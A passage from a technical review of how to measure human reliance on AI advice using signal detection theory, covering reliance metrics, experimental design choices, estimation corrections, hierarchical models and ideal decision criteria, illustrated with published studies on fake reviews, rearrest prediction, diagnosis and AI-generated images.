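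Either measure can mislead on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The 100 participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but it mostly reflects a reluctance to switch, since these participants also kept 70.4% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right. The two averages give a d′ of only 0.04 because participants kept their first answers about equally often whether or not they should have.

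(Schemmer and colleagues use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance only for disagreements. Raees and Papangelis note that an older convention, used in 10 of their 22 studies, also counts it as over-reliance when a person and an AI make the same mistake independently.)

### The same person in different designs

Because RAIR and RSR leave out agreements, they can't be compared directly with acceptance rates from a concurrent experiment. The contingent criterion model from the previous section shows how much the two can differ.

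The person in that section's example has a d′ of 1 on their own, and their criterion for saying "yes" moves from 0 to −0.5 when the AI says "yes". In a hypothetical experiment, they see 1,000 cases where "yes" is right and 1,000 where it is wrong, and the AI says "yes" to all of them. As before, their evidence is independent of the AI's within each group.

| | "Yes" is right | "Yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
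| Says "yes" before the advice | 691 | 309 |
| Says "no", then switches to "yes" | 150 | 191 |
| Says "no" and keeps it | 159 | 500 |

The person switches only when the evidence lies between −0.5 and 0. Among disagreements, they adopt right advice in 150 of 309 cases (49%) and wrong advice in 191 of 691 (28%). Different designs and analyses would describe this person as follows:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
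|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice (matching answers) | 69% | 31% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Concurrent, all cases | 84% | 50% | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Sequential, disagreements only | 49% | 28% | 0.56 | +0.31 |

The person uses the same evidence and rule throughout, but appears to have a clear tendency to accept advice in one analysis and to reject it in another. Discrimination also seems to fall by almost half. This happens because the person's own evidence already pointed away from the advice in every disagreement, which also affected the averages from Berger and colleagues.

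The evaluator can avoid this by calculating acceptance over all final answers in the sequential experiment, including those that matched the AI from the start. For this person, that gives 841 of 1,000 and 500 of 1,000, the same as in the concurrent experiment. This method works only if answering first doesn't change how people respond to the advice, which has to be tested. The disagreement rates still show how often the advice changed an answer.

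### An experiment on predicting rearrest

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) directly compared the concurrent and sequential designs. They asked 531 online workers to predict whether real offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. For each offender, participants read a short profile, estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They first judged 14 offenders without AI help, learning the outcome each time, and then 25 with help from a risk model that was right about two-thirds of the time.

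In the "anchoring" condition, which was concurrent, participants saw the model's probability alongside the profile. In the "non-anchoring" condition, which was sequential, they answered both questions before seeing it and could then revise:

| | Anchoring | Non-anchoring, first answer | Non-anchoring, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the model's probability | 16.1 points | 18.8 points | 13.3 points |
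| Yes-or-no prediction matches the model's | 65.4% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy of yes-or-no predictions | 57.4% | – | 57.6% |

People who answered before seeing the model's probability ended closer to it than people who saw it first. Anchoring should have had the opposite effect, so Fogliato and colleagues found no evidence of it. Their result conflicts with an earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people who answered first performed better. The conditions also differed in more than the order of the advice. Participants who answered twice spent an average of 14.9 minutes on their 40 offenders, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others, so the extra time or the second look may have affected the result.

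Participants' final answers matched the model's in 65.4% of cases, but 61.7% of their first answers already did, so the final rate doesn't show that people followed the model most of the time. Two independent judges with similar accuracies would agree in only about half of cases. Higher initial agreement is to be expected here because participants and the model used much of the same information, such as age and prior arrests.

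Participants changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, but agreement with the model rose by only 3.7 percentage points. Because there were only two possible answers, every change was either toward the model's answer or away from it, so about 7% of answers must have moved toward it and 3% away. People therefore switched to the model's answer in about 18% of disagreements (7% out of 38%).

Participants saw only the model's probability, which could explain why some who initially agreed with the model changed their answers. The researchers counted a probability of 45% as a "no" from the model, but someone who had expected 20% and answered "no" might see 45% as a reason to change to "yes". An analysis limited to initial disagreements would miss these changes, although the advice probably caused many of them.

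Measured reliance also depended on which question participants answered. They moved their probability estimates 37% of the way to the model's on average, but rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction. They reported revising 59% of their probability estimates and 34% of their yes-or-no predictions.

Some earlier researchers had asked only for probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a "yes". Fogliato and colleagues could test this shortcut, because their participants answered both questions. When participants put the probability below 50%, they still predicted rearrest 26% of the time. Taking rearrest as the signal, the error rates for the two methods give:

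| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own yes-or-no predictions | 68.0% | 49.2% | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probabilities converted at 50% | 59.6% | 40.8% | 0.48 | −0.01 |

The shortcut leaves discrimination almost unchanged but removes the clear bias toward predicting rearrest, so a researcher who uses it would wrongly conclude that people had no bias.

Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the model's. They separated the payoff lost by following the model too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). When people answered first, reliance loss was lower and discrimination loss was slightly higher. Equal accuracy had hidden these differences, partly because the best achievable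 result differed between the two conditions.

Answering first therefore seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance on the model without helping them choose when to rely on it. The evidence is weaker than a comparison of two sequential conditions would provide, because participants in the anchoring condition gave no first answers for these offenders. We therefore have to infer how often they disagreed with the model.

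### How often and where the AI is wrong

A good classifier makes few mistakes, so a representative sample of its output contains little wrong advice. Researchers often include extra wrong advice so that they can estimate the false-alarm rate with fewer cases. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but showed each participant eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified.

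In principle, this need not change d′, because H and F are each calculated within one kind of advice. But it changes the effect of the advice on accuracy. Participants without explanations were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it, so the AI seemed to make them slightly worse. Now suppose that they had seen the classifier at its real accuracy, with the same switching rates and the same accuracy before the advice:

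| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that the advice corrects | 6.6% of cases | 11.3% of cases |
| Right first answers that the advice spoils | 7.8% of cases | 2.2% of cases |
| Change in accuracy | −1.2 points | +9.1 points |

The calculated loss of 1.2 points is close to the observed 1.6. The same behaviour that slightly lowered accuracy in the experiment would have raised it to about 65% with the real classifier, still far below the 86% that participants could have reached by accepting all its answers. The calculation assumes that people find the AI's errors no harder than other cases and would not switch more often if the AI were better, both of which are doubtful. Even so, we can learn little about how people would perform with the actual tool from their accuracy in an experiment with added errors.

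People can also rely very differently on two classifiers with the same error rate. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose a common cold, flu or dengue fever from ten symptoms. Each participant used two classifiers in random order, in a sequential design with 60 cases for each. The researchers had trained one classifier on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue, a class imbalance that made it diagnose dengue too often. On the same test data, the classifiers were right 81.9% and 73.2% of the time, but participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each.

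| | Balanced classifier | Dengue-heavy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 58% | 75% |
| Right first answers given up when the AI was wrong (1 − RSR) | 42% | 25% |

With three possible answers, 1 − RSR can overstate how often people accept wrong advice, because someone who gives up a right answer may choose the third disease. The 42% and 25% are therefore upper limits on how often people with a right first answer accepted wrong advice. The person and the AI can also disagree when both are wrong, and neither reliance measure counts those cases.

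Von Felten and colleagues conclude that class imbalance disrupts people's ability to rely on an AI appropriately. They suggest that some participants noticed the systematic errors and stopped using the advice even when it was right. The instructions could also explain why participants rejected correct advice. Participants were told that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, but many of the cases in the experiment were dengue. If participants believed the instructions, they had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, even when it was correct. The RAIR of 12% may therefore partly reflect sensible use of a base rate that didn't apply to the cases in the experiment.

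The study also contains evidence that, in a sequential design, advice on earlier cases can influence first answers. Participants gave each first answer before seeing advice on that case, but these answers still gradually shifted toward dengue while they used the dengue-heavy classifier. With the balanced classifier, their first answers shifted away from dengue. A separate control group would show how much of this drift comes from the AI and how much from practice.

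Some researchers avoid the limits of a real classifier by simulating its output, which gives them full control over the number of errors. Raees and Papangelis count 7 studies with simulated AI and 15 with real AI. A real classifier's errors often fall mainly on the cases that people find hard. If the researcher places simulated errors at random, more of them will fall on easy cases, and people can catch them more easily than they would with the real tool.

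Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can learn to identify an AI's systematic errors but can't distinguish its random errors from correct advice. This is true only of people who judge the advice by the AI's past behaviour and can't judge the case themselves.

### What participants know, learn and earn

How readily a person should accept advice depends on how accurate the AI is, so an evaluator who calls participants' criterion too strict or too lenient needs to consider what they could have known about that accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was. They gave feedback on two training reviews and none on the 16 that counted, so participants had little chance to discover that half the advice was wrong. By contrast, Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the model's probabilities were well calibrated and used a plot to explain what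 that meant.

People can also learn an AI's accuracy from experience. In the oil game, each choice revealed how much oil the cell contained, which may explain why reliance followed the AI's accuracy. The AI's accuracy affected players' choices more than it affected their survey answers about how acceptable they found the AI. Solans and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people that an AI was accurate increased their reliance on it, but seeing it give correct recommendations increased their reliance more.

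Feedback improves people's own judgment as well. Fogliato and colleagues describe studies in which lay people predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. In a later study, people did considerably worse than the tool when the researchers removed feedback or lowered the proportion of offenders who were rearrested. A court may wait years to learn whether someone is rearrested, so an experiment with immediate feedback could overstate how well people would do in court, both alone and when judging the tool's advice.

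Payment is another choice that researchers often leave unexplained. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers on online workers making decisions with AI. Bonuses appear in 52 of them, but only 12 discuss how payment may have affected the results, and 8 don't mention payment. The few studies that varied payment had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust within the limited range it tested. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since trust and reliance are different.

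A bonus also affects which criterion is best. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, so believing a fake review cost a participant the same as rejecting a genuine one. In a hospital, missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Doctors who readily accept a "tumour" label at work might sensibly be stricter in an experiment that pays for accuracy, so c measured in such an experiment may not apply to the clinic.

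In a sequential design, researchers also have to decide whether to pay for the first answer. Participants who know that only the final answer counts could rush the first one, which would create extra mistakes for the AI to correct. Fogliato and colleagues based the bonus in the non-anchoring condition only on final answers, but didn't tell participants this, so that they would put equal effort into both answers.

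Finally, the results depend on how well participants can do the task. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices. Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.28 for someone with no bias. If such a person's errors were independent of the classifier's, and they adopted its advice in 29% of the disagreements where it was right, they would also adopt it in 24% of those where it was wrong, for a d′ of 0.14. The observed d′ was 0.04, which is not far below that. Participants may therefore have used the advice almost as well as their knowledge of fake reviews allowed, and more skilled people could get a very different result with the same classifier.

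## Estimating discrimination and bias from the responses

The formulas for d′ and c take two rates, but an experiment yields counts, and the AI often gives very few wrong answers. Before comparing people or conditions, the evaluator has to convert the counts to rates, correct any rates of 0 or 1, and work out how uncertain the resulting estimates are.

### From counts to d′

Suppose an AI answers 30 questions, 24 correctly and 6 incorrectly. A user accepts all 24 correct answers and 3 of the incorrect ones.

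The first step is to sort the responses into the two-by-two table and decide where to put answers such as "not sure". In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged whether their teammates were AI or human, and the researchers counted "not sure" as neither judgment. If people say "not sure" mainly in hard cases, leaving out those answers makes their discrimination look better than it is.

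The user in the example always gave a definite answer, but the hit rate is 24/24, and z(1) is infinite. Most researchers deal with this by adjusting the counts. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each of the four cells, so each row total rises by 1:

$$H^* = \frac{24 + 0.5}{24 + 1} = 0.98, \qquad F^* = \frac{3 + 0.5}{6 + 1} = 0.50$$

Because z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is 2.05 and c is −1.03. The user seems to discriminate well and to have a strong tendency to accept.

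A common alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. It replaces 24/24 with 23.5/24, which gives a d′ of 2.04, so the choice of correction hardly matters here. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules in simulations. The log-linear correction usually had the smaller bias and always underestimated d′, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. Both did badly when the simulated observer said "yes" to almost everything, which corresponds to a user who accepts nearly all advice. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56.

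Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, also tried replacing a perfect count with one 0.0001 lower, to see how much the size of the correction matters. For the user in the example, this would give a d′ of about 4.5 from the same 30 responses. Accepting all 24 right answers is compatible with any true acceptance rate above about 88%, and the correction picks one value from that range.

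The log-linear correction also caps d′. If the AI gives 24 right and 6 wrong answers, even a user who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one gets a d′ of only 3.52. A user whose true acceptance rates are 98% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones has a true d′ of 2.05, but would average about 1.84 over many such experiments. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found in simulations that the number of trials, the number of participants, their variance and the difficulty of the task can also distort d′.

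### How many AI errors a study needs

d′ would be 1.69 if the user had accepted 4 wrong answers instead of 3, and 2.42 if the user had accepted 2. Changing one response to a wrong answer therefore changes d′ by about 0.37. Rejecting a single right answer would lower d′ by 0.50, because z changes fastest when the rate is near 0 or 1.

The usual large-sample formula for the variance of d′ adds the uncertainty from the two kinds of advice:

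$$\text{Var}(d') \approx \frac{H(1-H)}{N_{\text{right}}\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{N_{\text{wrong}}\,\varphi(z(F))^2}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Entering the corrected rates gives 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.61, so the standard error is about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.6, or from poor to almost perfect discrimination. This interval is itself approximate. Miller found the standard method quite accurate only with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind, and recommended computing the distribution directly for smaller samples.

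User A from the first section, who saw 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones, has a standard error of 0.34. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the 20 wrong labels. Now suppose an evaluator wants 50 AI errors, the lower end of Miller's range, from someone with A's acceptance rates:

| AI accuracy | Cases needed for 50 errors | Time at 30 seconds per case | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
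| 80% | 250 | 2 hours | 0.22 |
| 90% | 500 | 4 hours | 0.20 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 8 hours | 0.19 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 42 hours | 0.18 |

The last row takes twenty times as long as the first and is barely more precise, because nearly all the extra cases are ones where the AI is right. Adding wrong advice reduces the time needed, but participants may then learn to trust the AI less than they should at work.

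Measures that use only disagreements need still more cases. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was wrong and the person's own answer was right in about 13% of cases. At that rate, one person would have to judge about 385 cases to produce 50 of these. In one of the datasets, 20 dermatologists each judged 24 skin lesions, which would give about three such cases per dermatologist.

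Estimating only a group average requires fewer errors per person. If 50 people's true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person's estimate has a standard error of 0.8, the average has a standard error of about 0.13. However, averaging doesn't remove the bias that the corrections introduce, because it tends to shift everyone's estimate in the same direction.

Unequal numbers of trials can create false differences between conditions. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which all participants had the same true d′ of 2.56. Half of the participants had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials had a significantly higher average d′ in 8.8% of experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. This could also happen in a study that compares an AI with few errors and an AI with many, so an evaluator should match the numbers of right and wrong answers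 or collect enough of both that the correction doesn't matter.

### Catching errors in AI text

Having few errors per person is also a problem for employers who want to test how well candidates work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which candidates check an AI's draft for errors planted by the testers. The signal is an unsupported statement, so correcting one is a hit and changing a true statement is a false alarm. The paper uses the same formulas for d′ and c, with the log-linear correction.

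Suppose a draft has 4 errors and 16 true statements. Two candidates correct all the errors, but one also changes 2 true statements, for a d′ of 2.33, and the other changes 8, for a d′ of 1.28. A test that counted only corrected errors would give both full marks. Peh and colleagues argue that such scoring rewards suspicion and recommend placing statements that are surprising but true beside the errors.

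With only 4 errors, the first candidate's d′ has a standard error of about 0.9, so one draft isn't enough to rank these two people reliably. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity across several drafts. The tester also has to check what the AI can do alone. In Peh and colleagues' simulations, a current model given both a draft and its source corrected every error in all 15 runs. A candidate who could paste both into the AI would get a high d′ without checking anything.

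### Combining people and cases

When each person sees few errors, it is tempting to average everyone's acceptance rates and calculate d′ once. This gives the wrong answer if people have different criteria. Suppose two users both have a d′ of 1.5, but one readily accepts advice and the other rarely does:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient user (c = −1) | 96% | 60% | 1.50 |
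| Strict user (c = +1) | 40% | 4% | 1.50 |
| Average of the two rates | 68% | 32% | 0.94 |

Averaging the two users' rates before calculating d′ gives a value more than a third lower than either user's own d′. Calculating d′ for each person first avoids this, but gives the same weight to someone who saw 3 AI errors as to someone who saw 50.

A hierarchical model estimates all the people together instead. It treats each person's d′ and c as draws from a group distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from the same data. A version that also allows for differences between cases gives the probability that person i accepts the advice on case j as

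$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \Phi\!\left(x_j\,d_i - c_i + u_j\right)$$

where x is +½ if the advice is right and −½ if it is wrong. The terms d and c are the person's discrimination and criterion, and u is how convincing the advice on that case is compared with other advice of the same kind. Each of the three has its own normal distribution. In a Bayesian version, the researcher also specifies a prior for the means and spreads, and the result is a range of plausible values for every quantity.

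The model pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the group mean. If the group has a mean d′ of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of 2.05 with a standard error of 0.8 would move to about 1.45. With a standard error of 0.2, it would move only to 1.93. The model also works with the raw counts, so it doesn't need a correction for rates of 0 or 1.

Simulations support hierarchical fitting for small experiments. *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* simulated groups of 10 or 20 people with 20 to 180 trials each, using a two-part model of how people read medical images. Hierarchical fits recovered the true values well throughout, while separate maximum-likelihood fits were much less reliable, especially with 10 people and 20 trials. The advantage depends on people being similar enough for a single group distribution to describe them, so a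 study that mixes novices with specialists should give each group its own mean.

Researchers often account for differences between people but not for differences between cases. This is a serious omission when the AI makes few errors, because everyone may be reacting to the same ones. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, 91 people each judged the same 50 book reviews, and the AI was right about 84% of them, so the 728 judgments made with wrong advice concern only eight reviews. If those eight errors were easy to spot, the whole group would seem to discriminate well.

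Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few AI errors. If the convincingness of wrong advice varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the evidence scale, this variation alone adds a standard error of 0.18 (0.5/√8) to d′ with eight errors and 0.07 with 50, whether 90 or 9,000 people take part. A model without a term for cases treats the 728 judgments as independent evidence about AI errors and gives an interval that is far too narrow. Ignoring differences between cases also tends to lower the estimate of d′, for the same reason that averaging over different criteria does.

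### An experiment in which the advice gets worse

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) used a hierarchical Bayesian model to test whether telling people to be sceptical improves their use of AI advice. They ran four experiments at Paderborn University and online, with 131 participants in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to learn from examples. Others judged whether images of faces and everyday objects were real or AI-generated.

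In a first session, participants judged 216 images without advice. In a second session, at least a day later for those in the laboratory, they judged the same images with labels that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had constructed. The labels were right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Each participant saw about 44 wrong labels on average.

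Before the second session, all participants learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. Half also received a sceptical instruction, which stated that errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The signal in the researchers' model was the category of the image, so d′ measures the quality of the final decisions. It rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. It was about 2.0 in the first phase, 1.3 to 1.4 while the advice was poor, and 2.0 again afterwards. The sceptical instruction did not increase the average improvement over the first session, which was 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it. Peters and Scharlau report a benefit from it in only one of the four experiments.

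Peters and Scharlau then calculated the change in d′ separately for images with right and wrong labels. Right labels raised d′ by 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the neutral group, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups excluded zero. Wrong labels lowered d′ by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, a difference that could easily be zero. They conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) slightly at most, and that it increased under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

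A criterion shift of s toward the AI's label would explain both results. When trials are split this way, such a shift changes d′ by +2s in one set and −2s in the other. The reported changes fit a shift of about 0.55 in the neutral group and 0.51 in the sceptical group, plus a general improvement of about 0.4 in both, perhaps from practice. So the instruction may only have made people slightly less willing to follow the AI.

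The acceptance counts support this reading. With "the label is right" as the signal, they give:

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right labels | 10,346 of 12,050 (85.9%) | 8,942 of 10,504 (85.1%) |
| Accepts wrong labels | 1,413 of 3,070 (46.0%) | 1,182 of 2,672 (44.2%) |
| d′ | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| c | −0.49 | −0.45 |

Discrimination is practically the same in both groups, and the criterion differs by 0.04. These figures pool everyone's responses, which probably understates d′ but affects both groups in much the same way.

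The first session also shows how often people would have agreed with the labels without seeing them. Their unaided answers matched 66% of the right labels and 33% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.86 and a c of 0. The advice therefore moved the criterion by almost half a standard deviation.

Switching is harder to interpret because the sessions took place on different occasions, and people don't always give the same answer twice. When participants' first answer differed from the label, their second answer matched the label in 74% of cases where the label was right and 35% where it was wrong. If their answers in the two sessions had been independent and right two-thirds of the time, they would have "switched" in about 66% and 33% of those cases without seeing any advice. The true rates without advice are probably lower, since images that are hard in one session tend to be hard in the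 other, but measuring how much lower would require a second unaided session.

Each person saw far fewer wrong labels than right ones, which makes the estimates for wrong labels less certain, and the model accounts for this. But it has no term for differences between images, even though pilot tests had found the faces very hard for some people and the objects easy for others. Its intervals may therefore be too narrow, and the small difference for right labels is weaker evidence than it seems.

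### Drift of the criterion within a session

Another problem arises when the AI's advice gets worse, because people may become stricter once they notice the errors. If the criterion drifts for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy, pooling responses across the session lowers d′, as pooling the lenient and strict users did.

If the criterion follows the AI's accuracy, pooling can raise d′ instead. Suppose a person in the Paderborn design has an advice d′ of 1, with c at −1 while the AI is 90% accurate and at 0 during the three poor blocks. Two-thirds of the wrong labels appear in the poor blocks, when the person is stricter, while three-quarters of the right labels appear when the person is more lenient. The pooled rates are 87% and 44%, which give a d′ of 1.30. The increase reflects the person noticing that the AI has become less accurate, not a better ability to tell which labels are wrong.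 An evaluator can check for this by estimating c separately for each phase, or by fitting a model in which c can change gradually over the trials.

### Unequal variances and confidence ratings

So far, the evidence for right and wrong advice has had the same spread. This may be unrealistic, since some AI errors are absurd and others are very convincing. Suppose the evidence for wrong advice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, and the evidence for right advice has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A person rates each piece of advice as surely wrong, probably wrong, probably right or surely right. The evaluator can then calculate d′ as if the person had accepted the advice at each of three cutoffs:

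| Accepts advice rated | Right advice | Wrong advice | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely right | 50% | 12% | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Probably right or better | 84% | 34% | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Probably wrong or better | 98% | 66% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The person's ability is the same in every row, but d′ falls as the criterion becomes stricter. An instruction to be sceptical could therefore seem to reduce discrimination even if it changed only the criterion.

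With ratings, the evaluator can detect this by plotting z(H) against z(F) for the three cutoffs. If the evidence is normal, the points lie on a straight line, whose slope s is the standard deviation for wrong advice divided by that for right advice. Equal variances give a slope of 1. Here the slope is 1.25, and a measure called d_a allows for it:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + s^2}}\,\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr]$$

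All three rows give a d_a of 1.33, which corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein recommend d_a for research on recognition memory, where they are concerned about the number of false discoveries. Berger and colleagues assumed equal variances in their analysis of advice-taking, so some of the variation in d′ between their datasets could come from differences in criterion.

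Ratings also reduce the need for corrections. Hautus points out that an evaluator can usually merge neighbouring categories until no rate is 0 or 1. Any correction still needed must be smaller per cell because there are more cells. The simulations in *HMeta-d* used two confidence levels for each of two responses and a correction of 0.25 per cell instead of 0.5.

### The measure A′

Some researchers try to avoid assumptions about the distributions by using A′ ("A-prime"), an estimate of the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use it to score the explanations that come with film recommendations, and call it nonparametric. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

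$$A' = 0.5 + \frac{(H - F)(1 + H - F)}{4H(1 - F)}$$

A single point doesn't determine a whole curve, so any formula that computes an area from one point has to assume the shape of the rest of the curve. If the evidence follows the equal-variance normal model, A′ changes with the criterion. Someone with user A's discrimination (a d′ of 1.53) and no bias would have an A′ of 0.86. With a c of −1.5, the same person would accept 99% of right advice and 77% of wrong advice, and A′ would fall to 0.79, so an evaluator could mistake greater willingness to accept advice for poorer discrimination.

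When F is larger than H, the usual formula swaps the two rates and subtracts the fraction from 0.5. Son and Bolton print a plus sign there, which would make below-chance discrimination look above chance. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues switched to wrong advice at a higher rate than to right advice, so they would score 0.59 with the plus sign and 0.41 with the minus sign.

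## Calculating the best possible use of an imperfect classifier

An evaluator who has estimated a person's d′ and c still needs a benchmark for them. People in the Paderborn experiments accepted about 45% of wrong labels, but whether that was too many depends on how accurate the labels were and how well people could judge the images themselves. An evaluator can use Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) to calculate how an ideal user with the same ability would have used the same advice.

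### The ideal criterion after each answer

As in the earlier examples, the person judges each case with one criterion after the AI answers "yes" and another after it answers "no". The ideal criteria follow from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that the signal is present, given what the AI has just answered. After a "yes", p is the AI's positive predictive value, the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The odds that the signal is present are then p/(1 − p), and the person's own look at the case multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the person should say "yes" whenever the resulting odds exceed 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

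$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

As before, ln β equals c multiplied by d′, so the ideal criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

where d′ is the person's unaided discrimination. Write c₊ for the ideal criterion after a "yes" and c₋ for the one after a "no". Each final hit rate mixes cases that the AI caught with cases that it missed. As *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to one of the experiments below, sets out, the team's rates are

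$$H^* = H_{\text{AI}}\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c_+\right) + (1 - H_{\text{AI}})\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c_-\right)$$

$$F^* = F_{\text{AI}}\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c_+\right) + (1 - F_{\text{AI}})\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c_-\right)$$

and the team's d′ is z(H*) − z(F*). Like the earlier derivation, the formulas assume independent errors.

### A worked example

Suppose an unbiased AI is right 85% of the time and the two states are equally common. A "yes" is then right with probability 0.85, so β* is 0.15/0.85 = 0.18, and its logarithm is −1.73. For a person with a d′ of 1, who is right 69% of the time without the AI, the ideal criterion is −1.73 after a "yes" and +1.73 after a "no". By the earlier formulas for acceptance, this person should accept Φ(0.5 + 1.73) = 99% of right advice and Φ(−0.5 + 1.73) = 89% of wrong advice.

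People often move their criterion less than they should, which psychologists call a sluggish beta. The table compares ideal use with a criterion that moves by only half a standard deviation, and adds a more able person, who is right in 84% of cases alone:

| | Criterion after "yes" | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, ideal | −1.73 | 99% | 89% | 85.5% |
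| d′ = 1, sluggish | −0.50 | 84% | 50% | 79.0% |
| d′ = 2, ideal | −0.87 | 97% | 45% | 90.7% |

The ideal user makes better decisions than the sluggish user with the same ability, even though the ideal user catches only 11% of the AI's errors and the sluggish user catches half. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones. The sluggish user overrides 75 of the wrong answers but also 135 of the right ones, and so gets 60 fewer cases right than the AI alone. The ideal user overrides only 16 wrong answers and 11 right ones, and so gets about 5 more cases right than the AI alone.

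Accepting a lot of wrong advice can therefore be the best a person can do. The acceptance rate for wrong advice is evidence of a poor criterion only if it differs from the ideal rate for someone with that person's ability. Here the two users have the same d′ for distinguishing right advice from wrong, so telling the ideal user to be more vigilant would lower the team's accuracy unless it also improved their judgment.

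A person should override an 85% accurate AI only when their own evidence alone would make them more than 85% sure of the opposite answer. Someone with a d′ of 1 rarely has evidence that strong. To do at least as well as the AI alone, this person has to move the criterion by about 1.25, which means accepting 77% of wrong advice.

The best criterion depends on how rare signals are and on the relative costs of errors. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) multiplies β* by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose the same AI screens scans of which 10% show a tumour. Only 39% of its "tumour" labels are right, so with equal costs β* is 1.59, and a reader with a d′ of 1 should set the criterion at +0.46, accepting about half of the right "tumour" labels and 17% of the wrong ones. If missing a tumour is ten times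 as bad as a false alarm, the criterion falls to −1.84 and the rates rise to 99% and 91%. Accepting either 17% or 91% of the AI's false alarms could therefore be reasonable, depending on the costs. The distance between the criteria for the AI's two labels stays constant, because it depends only on the AI's hit and false-alarm rates and the person's d′.

### How much a person and an AI can gain from each other

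Even ideal use often gains little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that a person could reach with a yes-or-no aid, choosing the aid's own criterion to suit the pair. A person and an aid who both have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, they reach 1.08, and if it is 2, they reach 2.06, barely more than the aid alone. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar also found a formula that closely approximates their results:

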